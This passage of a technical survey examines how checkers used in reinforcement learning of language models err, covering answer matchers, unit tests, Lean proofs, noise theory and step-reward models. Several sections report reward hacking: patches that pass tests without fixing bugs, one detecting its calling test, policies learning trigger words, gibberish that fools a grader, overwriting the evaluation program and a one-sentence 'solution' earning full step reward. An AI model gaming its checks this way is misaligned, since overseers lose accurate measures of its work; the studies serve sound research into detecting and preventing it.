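A real policy would not produce Xin's variants in the same proportions, so these percentages are not error rates in training. On actual model outputs, Huang and colleagues found that at least 98% of the answers accepted by three common matchers were right. Recall, the share of right answers that a matcher accepts, ranged from 95% on a standard set of competition problems to 78% for the weakest matcher on a harder set. On general science questions it was 35% to 58%. Recall also fell as the policy got stronger, because stronger models solve problems whose answers are more complicated to write down. *TinyV* (2025) identifies differences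 in language, formatting and notation as the main causes of right answers being rejected. Gupta and Joshi report that 38.5% of the 226,000 rejected responses in *TinyV*'s audit were right.

These rejections make training less effective. Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a matcher alone, and again with a small language model that rechecked every answer the matcher had rejected. The recheck raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 55.0% to 57.3% but made training take 25.7% longer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rechecking with a model built for that purpose raised the score from 41.4% to 45.0%.

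### Running tests

For a short program, unit tests run the code on stored inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. For a repair to existing software, the system applies the policy's patch to a copy of the code, then runs the tests that failed because of the bug and others that should still pass. The sample usually earns a reward only if every test passes. But passing shows only that the code works on the tested inputs, so tests are prone to false positives.

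*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how many tasks would accept a wrong patch. Rajan gave a language model the bug report, the tests and the beginning of the correct patch, and asked it to write patches that passed the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan then ran each passing patch and the correct one on further inputs, and counted the passing patch as an exploit only if the two behaved differently. With Claude Sonnet 4, 11 of 49 tasks (22.4%) from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software bugs, accepted an exploit. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average over three runs was 57.8%. One exploit checked which function had called it and behaved differently inside two of the tests.

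Gupta and Joshi give an older figure of 28.5% from the same audit. Without the comparison step, the new version would have produced almost the same figure, because on three tasks the correct fix was the only patch that passed.

A different patch is not always bad. With the stronger attacker, the difference appeared on an input described in the bug report in only 21.8% of tasks. Models exploit tests less often when they aren't told to cheat. Rajan examined 873 solutions that had passed their tests, taken from the training data of SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model. A language model judged 6.9% of them to be wrong fixes, but no person labelled these cases, and a second model disagreed on some.

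Tests can also be too strict. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks, which found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. Adding tests can make this worse. When Rajan had a language model write tests to block the exploits, the correct patch failed 61.9% of the new tests.

Model-written checkers can work well when the property to check is narrow. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a separate program for each theorem to test proposed counterexamples. One of the researchers reviewed 177 of the trained models' attempts, confirmed 99 of the checkers' 101 acceptances and 74 of their 76 rejections, and found no sign of reward hacking. A program can check a counterexample by testing a fixed list of conditions, whereas someone writing a test suite has to anticipate every way the code might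 go wrong.

### Checking formal proofs

With a proof checker such as Lean, the policy writes its proof in a formal language in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program called the kernel verifies each step. If the kernel accepts a proof that contains no placeholders or added assumptions, the theorem holds exactly as stated. The checker needs no reference proof, so two completely different proofs can both earn the reward. Formal proofs are now common in AI mathematics. About 45% of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI posted in October 2026 came with computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026).

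The kernel certifies only the formal statement, not whether that statement captures the intended problem. For example, any claim about all even primes greater than 2 has a trivial proof, because no such numbers exist. A formula copied from a textbook may also change its meaning in Lean, where subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five sets of Lean problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, it reported 4,833 findings, 398 of them mechanically proven, including statements that were trivially true and others that were impossible to prove.

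If the formal statements are fixed before training begins, experts can inspect them once. The risk of error is greater when a model translates each new answer into a formal statement during training, because every translation can introduce a mistake. Gupta and Joshi describe one such system, *JURY-RL* (2026), in which 84.5% of the accepted answers were right.

### The effect of random errors

How much error can training tolerate? Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived an answer for errors that occur at random. Suppose a checker accepts every right sample with the same probability, the true-positive rate (TPR), and every wrong sample with another, the false-positive rate (FPR). The difference between them is called Youden's index:

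$$J=\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}.$$

It is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for one that accepts samples at random, and negative for one that is more likely to accept a wrong sample than a right one.

Let *p* be the probability that the policy's sample on a given task is wrong. The average reward is then

$$q=(1-p)\,\mathrm{TPR}+p\,\mathrm{FPR}=\mathrm{TPR}-Jp.$$

Right samples earn TPR on average, which is *Jp* above this baseline. Wrong samples earn FPR, which is *J*(1 − *p*) below it. GRPO divides these differences by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ = √(*q*(1 − *q*)), so the average advantages in a large group are

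$$A_{\text{right}}=\frac{Jp}{\sigma},\qquad A_{\text{wrong}}=-\frac{J(1-p)}{\sigma},\qquad A_{\text{right}}-A_{\text{wrong}}=\frac{J}{\sigma}.$$

To find how quickly the policy improves, Rad and colleagues reduce it to a single parameter *z*, with *p* = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>). The derivative of the log probability with respect to *z* is 1 − *p* for a wrong sample and −*p* for a right one. Weighting each derivative by how often that kind of sample occurs and by its average advantage gives the expected change in *z*:

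$$p(1-p)A_{\text{wrong}}-(1-p)p\,A_{\text{right}}=-p(1-p)\frac{J}{\sigma}.$$

Since *p* itself changes by *p*(1 − *p*) per unit of *z*, the probability of a wrong sample evolves as

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where η is the learning rate. Every factor other than *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* determines the direction of learning. If *J* is positive, wrong samples gradually disappear. If it is zero, training has no consistent direction, and if it is negative, the policy gets worse until it is always wrong.

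In this model, noise with a positive *J* changes how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up. The noise can slow learning considerably. Without false negatives, the probability of a wrong sample eventually falls in proportion to 1/*t*², but with them only in proportion to 1/*t*. A policy that never produces a right sample learns nothing at any value of *J*, because *p* is then 1 and the expression is zero.

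Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen-2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, to write Python programs with GRPO. They corrupted the rewards at random to produce different values of *J*. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when *J* was positive and fell when it was negative, but the noisy runs did not catch up with clean training within the two passes through the data. Gupta and Joshi report that at *J* = 0.3 the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards.

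The formula gives one explanation for the gap between the two noisy scores. When most samples are wrong, frequent false positives tend to move the average reward closer to one half. This increases σ and slows learning even though *J* is the same.

### Two checkers on MATH-500

Gupta and Joshi report measured error rates from Cai and colleagues for two checkers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A rule-based matcher had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, so its *J* is 0.896 − 0 = 0.896. A language model used as a grader had 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives, so its *J* is 0.838 − 0.336 = 0.502. Both values are positive, so a policy would improve with either checker if the errors were random.

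Suppose only 5% of the policy's samples are correct. The model grader correctly accepts 0.05 × 0.838 = 4.2% of all samples and wrongly accepts 0.95 × 0.336 = 31.9%, so only 4.2 / 36.1, or about 12%, of the samples it rewards are correct. The matcher rewards only 4.5% of all samples, but all of those are correct.

The table shows the same calculation for easier tasks. Learning speed here means *J*/σ divided by its value for a perfect checker on the same task.

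| Share of samples that are right | Rewarded samples that are right: matcher | Rewarded samples that are right: model grader | Learning speed: matcher | Learning speed: model grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 12% | 94% | 23% |
| 50% | 100% | 71% | 90% | 51% |
| 90% | 100% | 96% | 68% | 37% |

The model grader does the most harm on hard tasks. At a 5% success rate, all eight samples in a group are wrong 66% of the time. Such a group leaves the policy unchanged when the matcher grades it, but the model grader accepts at least one wrong sample in 96% of these groups, and training then reinforces the accepted sample.

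If the grader's errors are random, these mistaken updates push in different directions and cancel out over many groups. But if the grader always accepts a particular kind of wrong answer, the mistaken updates all push the policy towards that kind of answer.

### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random checker errors with systematic ones, which depend on a property of the task or the sample. They trained two small models to add and subtract long decimals, a task with a perfect checker, and then built specific errors into that checker. Without these errors, both models improved from about 20% correct to about 90%.

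Moderate random errors mostly delayed this improvement. Systematic false negatives had the same effect, because the policy could learn to avoid them. When the checker rejected every answer in English, one model switched to Chinese. The other added repetitive English words that caused language-detection errors.

Systematic false positives did more damage. When the checker accepted any answer close enough to the right one, nearly every sample earned a reward by about step 50, and progress stalled. When it accepted any sample containing the word "Certainly", the policy learned to begin with that word. Its reasoning stayed mostly correct, but its accuracy also stalled early. When the trigger was "python", the policy wrote code-like text followed by an invented output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with clean rewards, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python".

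Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to two quantities: how often the trigger appears at the start of training, and its conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that a perfect checker would give to samples containing the trigger. Common triggers that accompany bad answers lead to collapse, while those that accompany good answers lead to a plateau. Rare triggers that accompany bad answers tend to disappear before they do any harm.

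A checker's initial error rate is therefore a poor predictor of how well training goes. In one experiment, Egashira and colleagues made the checker accept wrong answers only above the right answer, or only below it, instead of on both sides. This halved the accepted range and lowered the initial false-positive rate, but training went worse, probably because the reward now pushed the policy to overestimate or underestimate.

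*J* doesn't predict these failures either. The checker with the "python" trigger accepted every right answer, so its *J* was 1 − FPR, which can't be negative, yet accuracy collapsed. The derivation assumes that all wrong samples have the same chance of acceptance. If one kind of wrong sample always passes, GRPO can't distinguish it from a right one. Rad and colleagues show that when several kinds of sample earn the same reward, the one most common at the start eventually takes over. On a hard task, the most common kind may well be wrong. A trigger that works on every task is also easier to learn than correct arithmetic.

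Policies also learn to exploit such errors when researchers haven't planted them. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model to recheck rejected answers, which raised its recall on those answers from 49% to 62%. After about 450 training steps, the policy learned to give answers that the fine-tuned model wrongly accepted, such as a single "{" or a long run of gibberish. The measured reward rose sharply while the true success rate fell. Judges that grade open-ended answers and models that score individual steps have similar weaknesses.

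The most direct exploit is to change the checker. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Wu and Tang (*From Rebound to Remedy*, 2026) in which the policy could overwrite the program that evaluated its code. One model, Phi-4-mini, ended up overwriting it in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems.

### Why studies of noisy rewards disagree

Researchers disagree about whether noise hardly matters or ruins training. Much of this disagreement comes from testing different kinds of noise. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper than the Summit* (2025), Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for a random 40% of questions. Gupta and Joshi report that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without noise. When 50% of rewards were flipped, the model did not learn, as the theory predicts for *J* = 0. In *Noisy Data Is Destructive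 to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), Zhu and Kang replaced reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. The drop in performance grew steadily with the amount of noise, from 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong to 9.8 points when all were. These errors don't cancel out, because they reward mistakes that the model already tends to make.

The training setup also matters. Gupta and Joshi report that random flips in *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Those runs had a fixed length and a penalty for moving away from the starting model, whereas the claim that noise affects only training speed assumes unlimited training without a penalty. Omitting GRPO's usual clipping of updates seems to have added to the drop.

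More computation doesn't necessarily make up for noise in practice. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* trained models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems while varying the noise and the number of samples per problem. The accuracy gap persisted even with far more samples, though these experiments don't rule out convergence after much longer training. Tolerance for noise also differs between model families. In experiments by Lv and colleagues, a Llama model collapsed with only 30% of rewards flipped, where *J* is still 0.4.

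Some apparent robustness to checker errors may have nothing to do with the checker. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2026) found that random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. *J* is zero for random rewards, so the model can't have learned from them which answers were right. Gupta and Joshi note that the gains mostly did not appear in other model families and largely vanished on newer problems. One possible explanation is that the Qwen model had seen the benchmark during pretraining. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Another possible explanation is that clipping amplified behaviors the model already had.

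Ordinary unit tests make systematic errors, since a wrong program that passes once will pass every time. One might therefore expect training to plateau or collapse. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tested this on 250 tasks from MBPP, a collection of basic Python exercises. One set of runs used the original tests, about three per task. The other used roughly a hundred stricter tests per task from an extended version, MBPP+. Everything else was the same, including the 1.5-billion-parameter model, five random seeds and 400 training steps. Zhang fixed the main comparison and its margin of 1.5 percentage points before running the experiment.

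The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but did almost no damage to the model's ability. On held-out tasks, the runs with stricter tests finished only 0.20 points ahead, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.75. An audit of all 2,821 rewarded samples that failed the stricter tests found that about 48% were wrong, while the stricter tests had not established a real error in the rest.

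The share of false positives did not grow during training, and the untrained model already wrote the same wrong programs. Training seems to have rewarded existing mistakes without teaching the policy to look for weak tests. This is probably because each of these programs passed through a gap in the tests for one task, whereas writing "python" earned a reward on every task. The policy may also have been too weak to find a general exploit. Two other model families with 1 to 1.3 billion parameters gave similar results, but the experiment doesn't show what a much stronger policy would do over a longer run.

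Zhang drew just 16 samples per task before training and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones. These counts correlated at 0.80 with the false positives that training later rewarded, so developers can use them to find and repair the worst tests in advance.

### Correcting the reward, and learning only from failures

If a developer knows the error rates and the errors are random, there is a simple correction. The average observed reward is FPR for a wrong sample and FPR + *J* for a right one. Subtracting FPR and dividing by *J* therefore restores the correct averages:

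$$\hat r=\frac{r-\mathrm{FPR}}{J}.$$

For the model grader in the MATH-500 example, the corrected reward would be +1.32 for an acceptance and −0.67 for a rejection. Correct samples then receive an average reward of 1 and incorrect ones 0, although individual rewards are still often misleading. As *J* approaches zero, the corrected rewards become very large and noisy. GRPO's normalisation would cancel a correction made before it, so the correction has to come after normalisation.

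Cai and colleagues call this the backward correction. They also propose a forward correction that needs only the false-negative rate, which they estimate by having a small language model recheck some of the rejected answers. Gupta and Joshi report that, with real checkers, these methods gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over uncorrected rewards. *Noise-corrected GRPO* likewise assumes that *J* is positive and uses a single pair of error rates for all tasks. Neither approach addresses errors that become more common because the policy has learned to trigger them. The forward correction also failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong reference answers, even with the true error rates.

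Occasional access to a perfect checker helps with some systematic errors. In the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues, errors that had caused learning to plateau only delayed it when a perfect checker was used every tenth step. Preventing collapse required using one every second step. Few tasks that need an imperfect checker have a perfect one available that often.

Another option is to trust only the checker's rejections. A failed test proves that a program is wrong, provided the test itself is correct, while a pass proves much less. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, found that 21% to 65% of the programs that passed the public tests on three coding benchmarks were wrong, using samples from a 4-billion-parameter model. Their method, NOPO, never reinforces accepted samples directly. For each rejected sample *y*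 on task *x*, it minimises

$$\frac{c}{G}\cdot\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right),$$

where π<sub>ref</sub> is the reference policy, β controls how sharply the penalty fades, and *c* is the number of accepted samples in a group of *G*. The loss pushes down the probability of a rejected sample, but the push weakens once that sample has become less likely than it was under the reference policy.

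The factor *c*/*G* makes the push stronger when more of the group passed, and removes it when every sample failed, because the policy would then have nothing better to move towards. GRPO without division by the standard deviation gives each rejected sample an advantage of −*c*/*G*, so NOPO resembles that method with the positive updates removed.

The table shows the share of competitive programming problems in CodeContests that the 4-billion-parameter model solved. A problem counted as solved if any of the model's attempts was right.

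| Training method | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 41.2% | 51.1% |
| GRPO | 37.2% | 43.8% | 48.5% |
| NOPO | 26.9% | 50.5% | 67.0% |

NOPO let the model solve many more problems when given many attempts, but barely improved its first attempt. On LiveCodeBench, another programming benchmark, the model's single-attempt score fell from 26.0% to 25.3% with NOPO, while it reached 29.4% with GRPO. The policy learns from rejections what to avoid but not which answer is correct, so NOPO is most useful when something else can later choose among many attempts.

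NOPO also depends on a checker that catches a large share of the failures. The public tests caught 82% to 91% of wrong programs. When Xu and colleagues instead asked the model to look for errors in its own solutions to olympiad problems, it flagged only 9% to 13% of the wrong ones. NOPO's gains in that setting were small, and with an 8-billion-parameter model GRPO did slightly better than NOPO.

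## Scoring each step of the reasoning

An outcome reward has two weaknesses that even a perfect checker can't fix. It gives the policy nothing to learn from when every sample fails, and it scores a solution whose errors cancel out as highly as one with sound reasoning. Researchers proposed step rewards to address both.

Often every sample in a group fails. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model failed all its attempts on 45.6% of the problems in MATH and 82.9% of those in the harder DAPO-MATH. One pass of GRPO training lowered these shares only to 39.9% and 78.2%.

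Models also often reach right answers through flawed reasoning. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, rewarding only the final answer. Human annotators then read solutions with the right answer and found a mistake in 19.8% of them. The figure is rough, because it falls to 7.9% if two annotators must agree on the mistake and rises to 31.7% if one is enough.

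### Labels from people

The most direct way to score steps is to ask people. Uesato and colleagues showed annotators a problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and asked them to mark the first step with a major mistake. A step had a major mistake if it stated something false, or if nobody could reach the solution without undoing it. The researchers trained a reward model on the resulting 9,856 step labels, which covered 1,560 solutions. During reinforcement learning, the policy generated 96 candidates for each next step, the reward model picked the best one, and the policy learned to imitate the chosen steps.

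The resulting policy gave wrong answers on 12.9% of problems, and 3.8% of its right answers contained flawed reasoning. A policy trained with a reward model that had learned only from final answers did about as well, with 12.7% and 3.4%. That reward model's predictions agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the final-answer labels it had trained on, perhaps because recognising sound steps is the easiest way to predict a right answer to a school problem. Both policies had also started by imitating human solutions.

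In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI repeated the comparison on harder problems and with far more labels, collecting about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first mistake. The researchers mostly showed them solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. The reward model had to be mistaken about at least one step in each of these, which made the labels more informative. In a smaller simulation, a similar selection method made each label about as useful as 2.6 labels collected without it.

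The final reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems, choosing among as many as 1,860 samples per problem. On 234 recent exam questions in science and mathematics, it reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote. Lightman and colleagues did not use the model to train a policy, so their result shows only that step labels make a reward model better at selecting finished solutions, which is less demanding than providing a good training reward.

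Human step labels are expensive and contain many errors. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the labels in OpenAI's dataset are wrong. Language models can label steps more cheaply, but they also have trouble judging them. *PRO-Step* (2026) used a 32-billion-parameter model to label the steps of systems that search for documents and then answer questions. An audit with frontier models measured agreement by kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.82 for answers and 0.52 for searches, but only 0.12 for reasoning steps, where the labeller had to decide whether a passage added useful new information. The figure for reasoning steps is the least certain because they made up only 10% of the audit.

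### Estimating a step's value by finishing the solution

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the annotators with an answer matcher. A language model, the completer, continues a partial solution *N* times, and the matcher compares each final answer *a*<sub>j</sub> with the reference answer *a*\*. The share of successes estimates the value of the partial solution:

$$\hat V=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[a_j=a^*].$$

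Suppose 6 of 8 continuations succeed from the text before a step, and 2 of 8 succeed once the step is included. The estimated value falls from 0.75 to 0.25, so the step scores −0.5. Each estimate has a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 8), or about 0.15, which gives the difference a standard error of about 0.22. A 95% interval for the step's score runs from roughly −0.9 to −0.1. The step almost certainly did harm, but eight continuations are too few to measure how much. For a fall from 0.75 to 0.65 to be twice its standard error, the completer would need to generate about 170 continuations from each point.

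Math-Shepherd labels each step with the value after it instead of the change in value. It also reduces that value to a "hard" estimate, which is 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise. In the example, the harmful step would get a 1. When the true success rate is 25%, at least one of eight continuations succeeds 90% of the time. This may explain why the hard estimate became less accurate when the completer made more than four attempts. With four, it agreed best with 160 hand-labelled steps, at 86%.

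Wang and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions this way, trained a reward model on the labels, and used it to give a reward after each reasoning step during PPO. They compared this with PPO using a reward model that scores whole solutions.

| Policy and test | Before PPO | Reward for whole solution | Reward for each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 77.9% | 81.8% | 84.1% |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 28.6% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
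| LLaMA2-7B, GSM8K | 66.6% | 70.8% | 73.2% |
| LLaMA2-7B, MATH | 19.2% | 20.8% | 21.6% |

Step rewards did better in every comparison, by 0.8 to 2.4 points. The baseline was a learned reward model, so these results don't show that step rewards beat a direct check of the answer. The reward model also became less useful for choosing answers as the policy improved. Before PPO, choosing among Mistral-7B's answers by their step scores solved 37.3% of MATH problems, compared with 35.1% for a majority vote. After PPO, it solved 41.1%, compared with 42.3% for the vote.

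Labelling a ten-step solution with eight continuations per step requires generating 80 continuations. Later methods use Monte Carlo tree search, which arranges solutions as a tree so that one continuation improves the estimate for every partial solution on its path. *MM-PRM* (2025), which presents a step-reward model for mathematics problems with images, describes tree search as the most effective automatic method.

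All these methods measure whether a step is useful to the completer, not whether it is valid. A false step will get a high value if the completer corrects it, while a valid step towards a proof will get zero if the completer can't finish the proof. With a different completer, the false step may score low and the valid one high.

*Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) points out that earlier work never formally defined a correct step, and proposes counting a step as correct if at least one solution with the right final answer contains it. The hard estimate is a natural test of this property, but two sign errors that cancel also count as correct under this definition. Human labels mix usefulness and validity as well, since Uesato and colleagues counted dead ends as mistakes. Scoring steps from continuations also requires a final answer to check,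 so it can't be used for prose proofs or advice.

### Scores implicit in a trained model

PRIME, a method that Cui and colleagues introduced in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025), obtains step scores without step labels or continuations. It trains a second language model, π<sub>φ</sub>, and defines the score of a complete solution *y* to task *x* by comparing that model with a fixed reference model:

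$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_t\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

Training raises *r* for solutions that reach the right answer and lowers it for the rest. The log probability of a text is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, so *r* splits into one term per token, and adding the terms within a step gives that step's reward. If π<sub>φ</sub> assigns a step twice the probability that the reference model does, the step's reward is β log 2.

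The partial sums have a meaning similar to Math-Shepherd's values. Take the text up to token *t* and average e<sup>*r*/β</sup>, which is just π<sub>φ</sub>(*y*)/π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*), over all the ways the reference model might continue. The reference model's probabilities for the continuation cancel, and those of π<sub>φ</sub> add up to one, which leaves

$$\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\mid y_{\le t}\big]=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_{\le t}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{\le t}\mid x)}.$$

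The right-hand side is the sum of the token rewards so far, so this sum equals a kind of average of the final score over possible continuations, weighted towards the best ones. The identity is exact, but *r* is only a trained prediction of whether the final answer is correct and doesn't assess the logic of the steps.

PRIME keeps training π<sub>φ</sub> during reinforcement learning, using an answer checker's verdicts on the policy's latest samples. It does this because a fixed step-reward model loses accuracy as the policy changes, according to Gupta and Joshi's account of PRIME.

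### Claims that a program can check

In some domains, a program can check the statements inside the reasoning. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, call this verifiable process supervision and tested it mainly on chess. They first trained models to imitate 10,000 synthetic analyses with a fixed layout. Each analysis considers three candidate moves and states, for example, what each move captures, how play might continue and how likely the player is to win. Simple text patterns can then extract every claim, and a program compares it with the rules of chess or the output of Stockfish, a chess engine. The total reward is

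$$R=R_{\text{form}}+R_{\text{acc}}+\lambda\sum_k w_k r_k,$$

where the first two terms reward the format and the chosen move, *r*<sub>k</sub> is the score for claims of type *k*, and λ sets the importance of the reasoning. The weights *w*<sub>k</sub> add up to one and shift during training towards the types of claim that the policy still gets wrong.

| Model and training | Best move chosen | Average error in claimed win rate | Move agrees with own analysis |
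|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, imitation only | 21.2% | 31.0 points | 96.1% |
| Then rewarded for the move | 53.4% | 45.2 points | 72.1% |
| Then rewarded for move and claims | 53.6% | 21.8 points | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, imitation only | 21.5% | 34.6 points | 97.8% |
| Then rewarded for the move | 54.1% | 73.2 points | 31.2% |
| Then rewarded for move and claims | 54.5% | 28.6 points | 98.5% |

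Rewarding only the move more than doubled accuracy but made the written analysis worse. After this training, one of the two models contradicted its own win rates in nearly 70% of positions. Rewarding the claims prevented this but hardly changed accuracy. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern on GSM8K with a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Accuracy was 76.0% with the outcome reward and 76.3% with both rewards, while the share of correct arithmetic statements rose from 65.8% to 90.5%. These results do not show whether a model uses the steps it writes.

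Some improvement was likely because training directly rewarded most of these measures. As a more independent test, three language models graded the chess explanations from 1 to 5. The version of Qwen3-8B trained with both rewards averaged 3.42, while an equally accurate version rewarded only for the move averaged 2.58, although that version had also skipped the imitation stage. The method needs a source of truth for each intermediate claim, which is available in chess but not in legal analysis. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) takes a related approach, in which a program checks each operation against the declared types of its inputs and outputs.

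### Combining the scores of many steps

Reinforcement learning normally maximises a sum of rewards. For a solution with *K* steps, Pan and colleagues write the objective as the expected value of *R*₁ + … + *R*<sub>K</sub>. If every acceptable step earns a positive score, the policy can raise this sum by writing more steps. The alternatives are to use the lowest step score or the product of the scores. In the following example, a sound step scores 0.9, a wrong one 0.2, and a harmless restatement of earlier steps 0.95.

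| Solution | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four sound steps | 3.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 |
| Four sound steps and six restatements | 9.3 | 0.9 | 0.48 |
| Three sound steps and one wrong | 2.9 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Three sound, one wrong and six restatements | 8.6 | 0.2 | 0.11 |

With a sum, the padded wrong solution scores more than twice as high as the concise sound one. Lightman and colleagues encountered potential padding early in their data collection, when some solutions got stuck in endless neutral steps that were reasonable but made little progress. A minimum removes the benefit of padding because only the worst step counts, but it also ignores differences among the other steps. A product can be read as the probability that every step is correct, and it penalises length even when the extra steps are harmless. Math-Shepherd used the minimum to choose among finished solutions, while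 Lightman and colleagues got their best results with the product.

Another solution is to reward the change in value at each step, as in the score of −0.5 above. These changes add up to

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}(V_k-V_{k-1})=V_K-V_0.$$

A restatement does not change the value, so it receives no reward. If *V*<sub>K</sub> is the answer checker's verdict, the step rewards sum to the outcome reward minus a constant for the task, so they redistribute credit within a solution without changing which solutions are best. This protection depends on accurate values. When a learned model also supplies *V*<sub>K</sub>, the policy can still gain reward from any ending that the model overrates.

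### Policies that exploit step-reward models

A step-reward model is a learned grader, so a policy can learn to produce text that the grader overrates. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, with a step-reward model as the only source of reward. The first step-reward model they used, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, predicts the chance of eventual success, so they used its score for the last step as the reward. The reward climbed from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but the policy's accuracy peaked at 3–4%.

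They then had a language model rephrase the trained policy's solutions to problems from the 2025 examination, keeping the mathematics the same. The average reward was 0.246 for the untrained policy, 0.641 for the trained one and 0.472 after rephrasing. Rephrasing therefore lowered the reward by 26% and removed 43% of the gain from training (0.169 of 0.395). The rest of the gain remained after rephrasing, but since accuracy stayed near zero, little of it can reflect correct solutions.

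The second reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, looks for the first wrong step, so Tiwari and colleagues used the minimum step score as the reward. This removed the incentive to pad solutions, but a solution that made no claims had no wrong step to penalize. Within 100 training steps, the policy was earning a perfect reward with zero accuracy by writing a single sentence that promised to solve the problem step by step.

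Tests before training had not predicted this collapse. The researchers had searched for 100-token strings that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. On unseen problems, such a string raised the small Skywork model's average score from 0.305 to 0.924 but lowered the Qwen model's from 0.287 to 0.245. Other tests did reveal weaknesses. For example, deleting the question lowered the Qwen model's score by only 0.07 on average, even though a solution can't be judged without knowing the problem. The training problems were also far too hard for such a small policy, so it could rarely earn a reward by solving them correctly.

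Agrawal and colleagues ran a similar experiment on easier problems. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on MATH, using the product of the same Qwen reward model's step scores as the reward. The trained policy solved 31.16% of GSM8K, compared with 71.11% for a policy trained with an answer checker in a separate run. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, the gap almost disappeared, at 92.00% and 92.33%. Size may not be the only reason, because the larger run updated only a small set of added parameters, which tends to limit how far a policy can change.

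Wrong solutions with high step scores were usually longer and had more steps than wrong solutions with low scores, even though adding a step can never raise a product of scores below one. The reward model itself seems to have given higher scores to long, highly structured text. A second reward model, Math-Shepherd, did not. When Agrawal and colleagues trained only on hard problems, the policy that maximised the product averaged 0.51 under the reward model used in training but 0.03 under Math-Shepherd.

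### Step scores as a supplement to an answer checker

Agrawal and colleagues' method, VeriGate, uses step scores only when all eight samples for a problem fail the answer check. Otherwise it is ordinary GRPO. In a failed group, it credits each step with the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps, then subtracts the group's average and divides by the standard deviation. The researchers also tested the parts separately on the 1.5-billion-parameter policy. The averages below give equal weight to six mathematics benchmarks.

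| Reward | GSM8K | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Answer checker only | 71.1% | 24.8% |
| Product of step scores, all problems | 31.2% | 10.0% |
| Separate credit for each step, all problems | 67.7% | 21.7% |
| Product of step scores, only when all samples fail | 71.0% | 26.7% |
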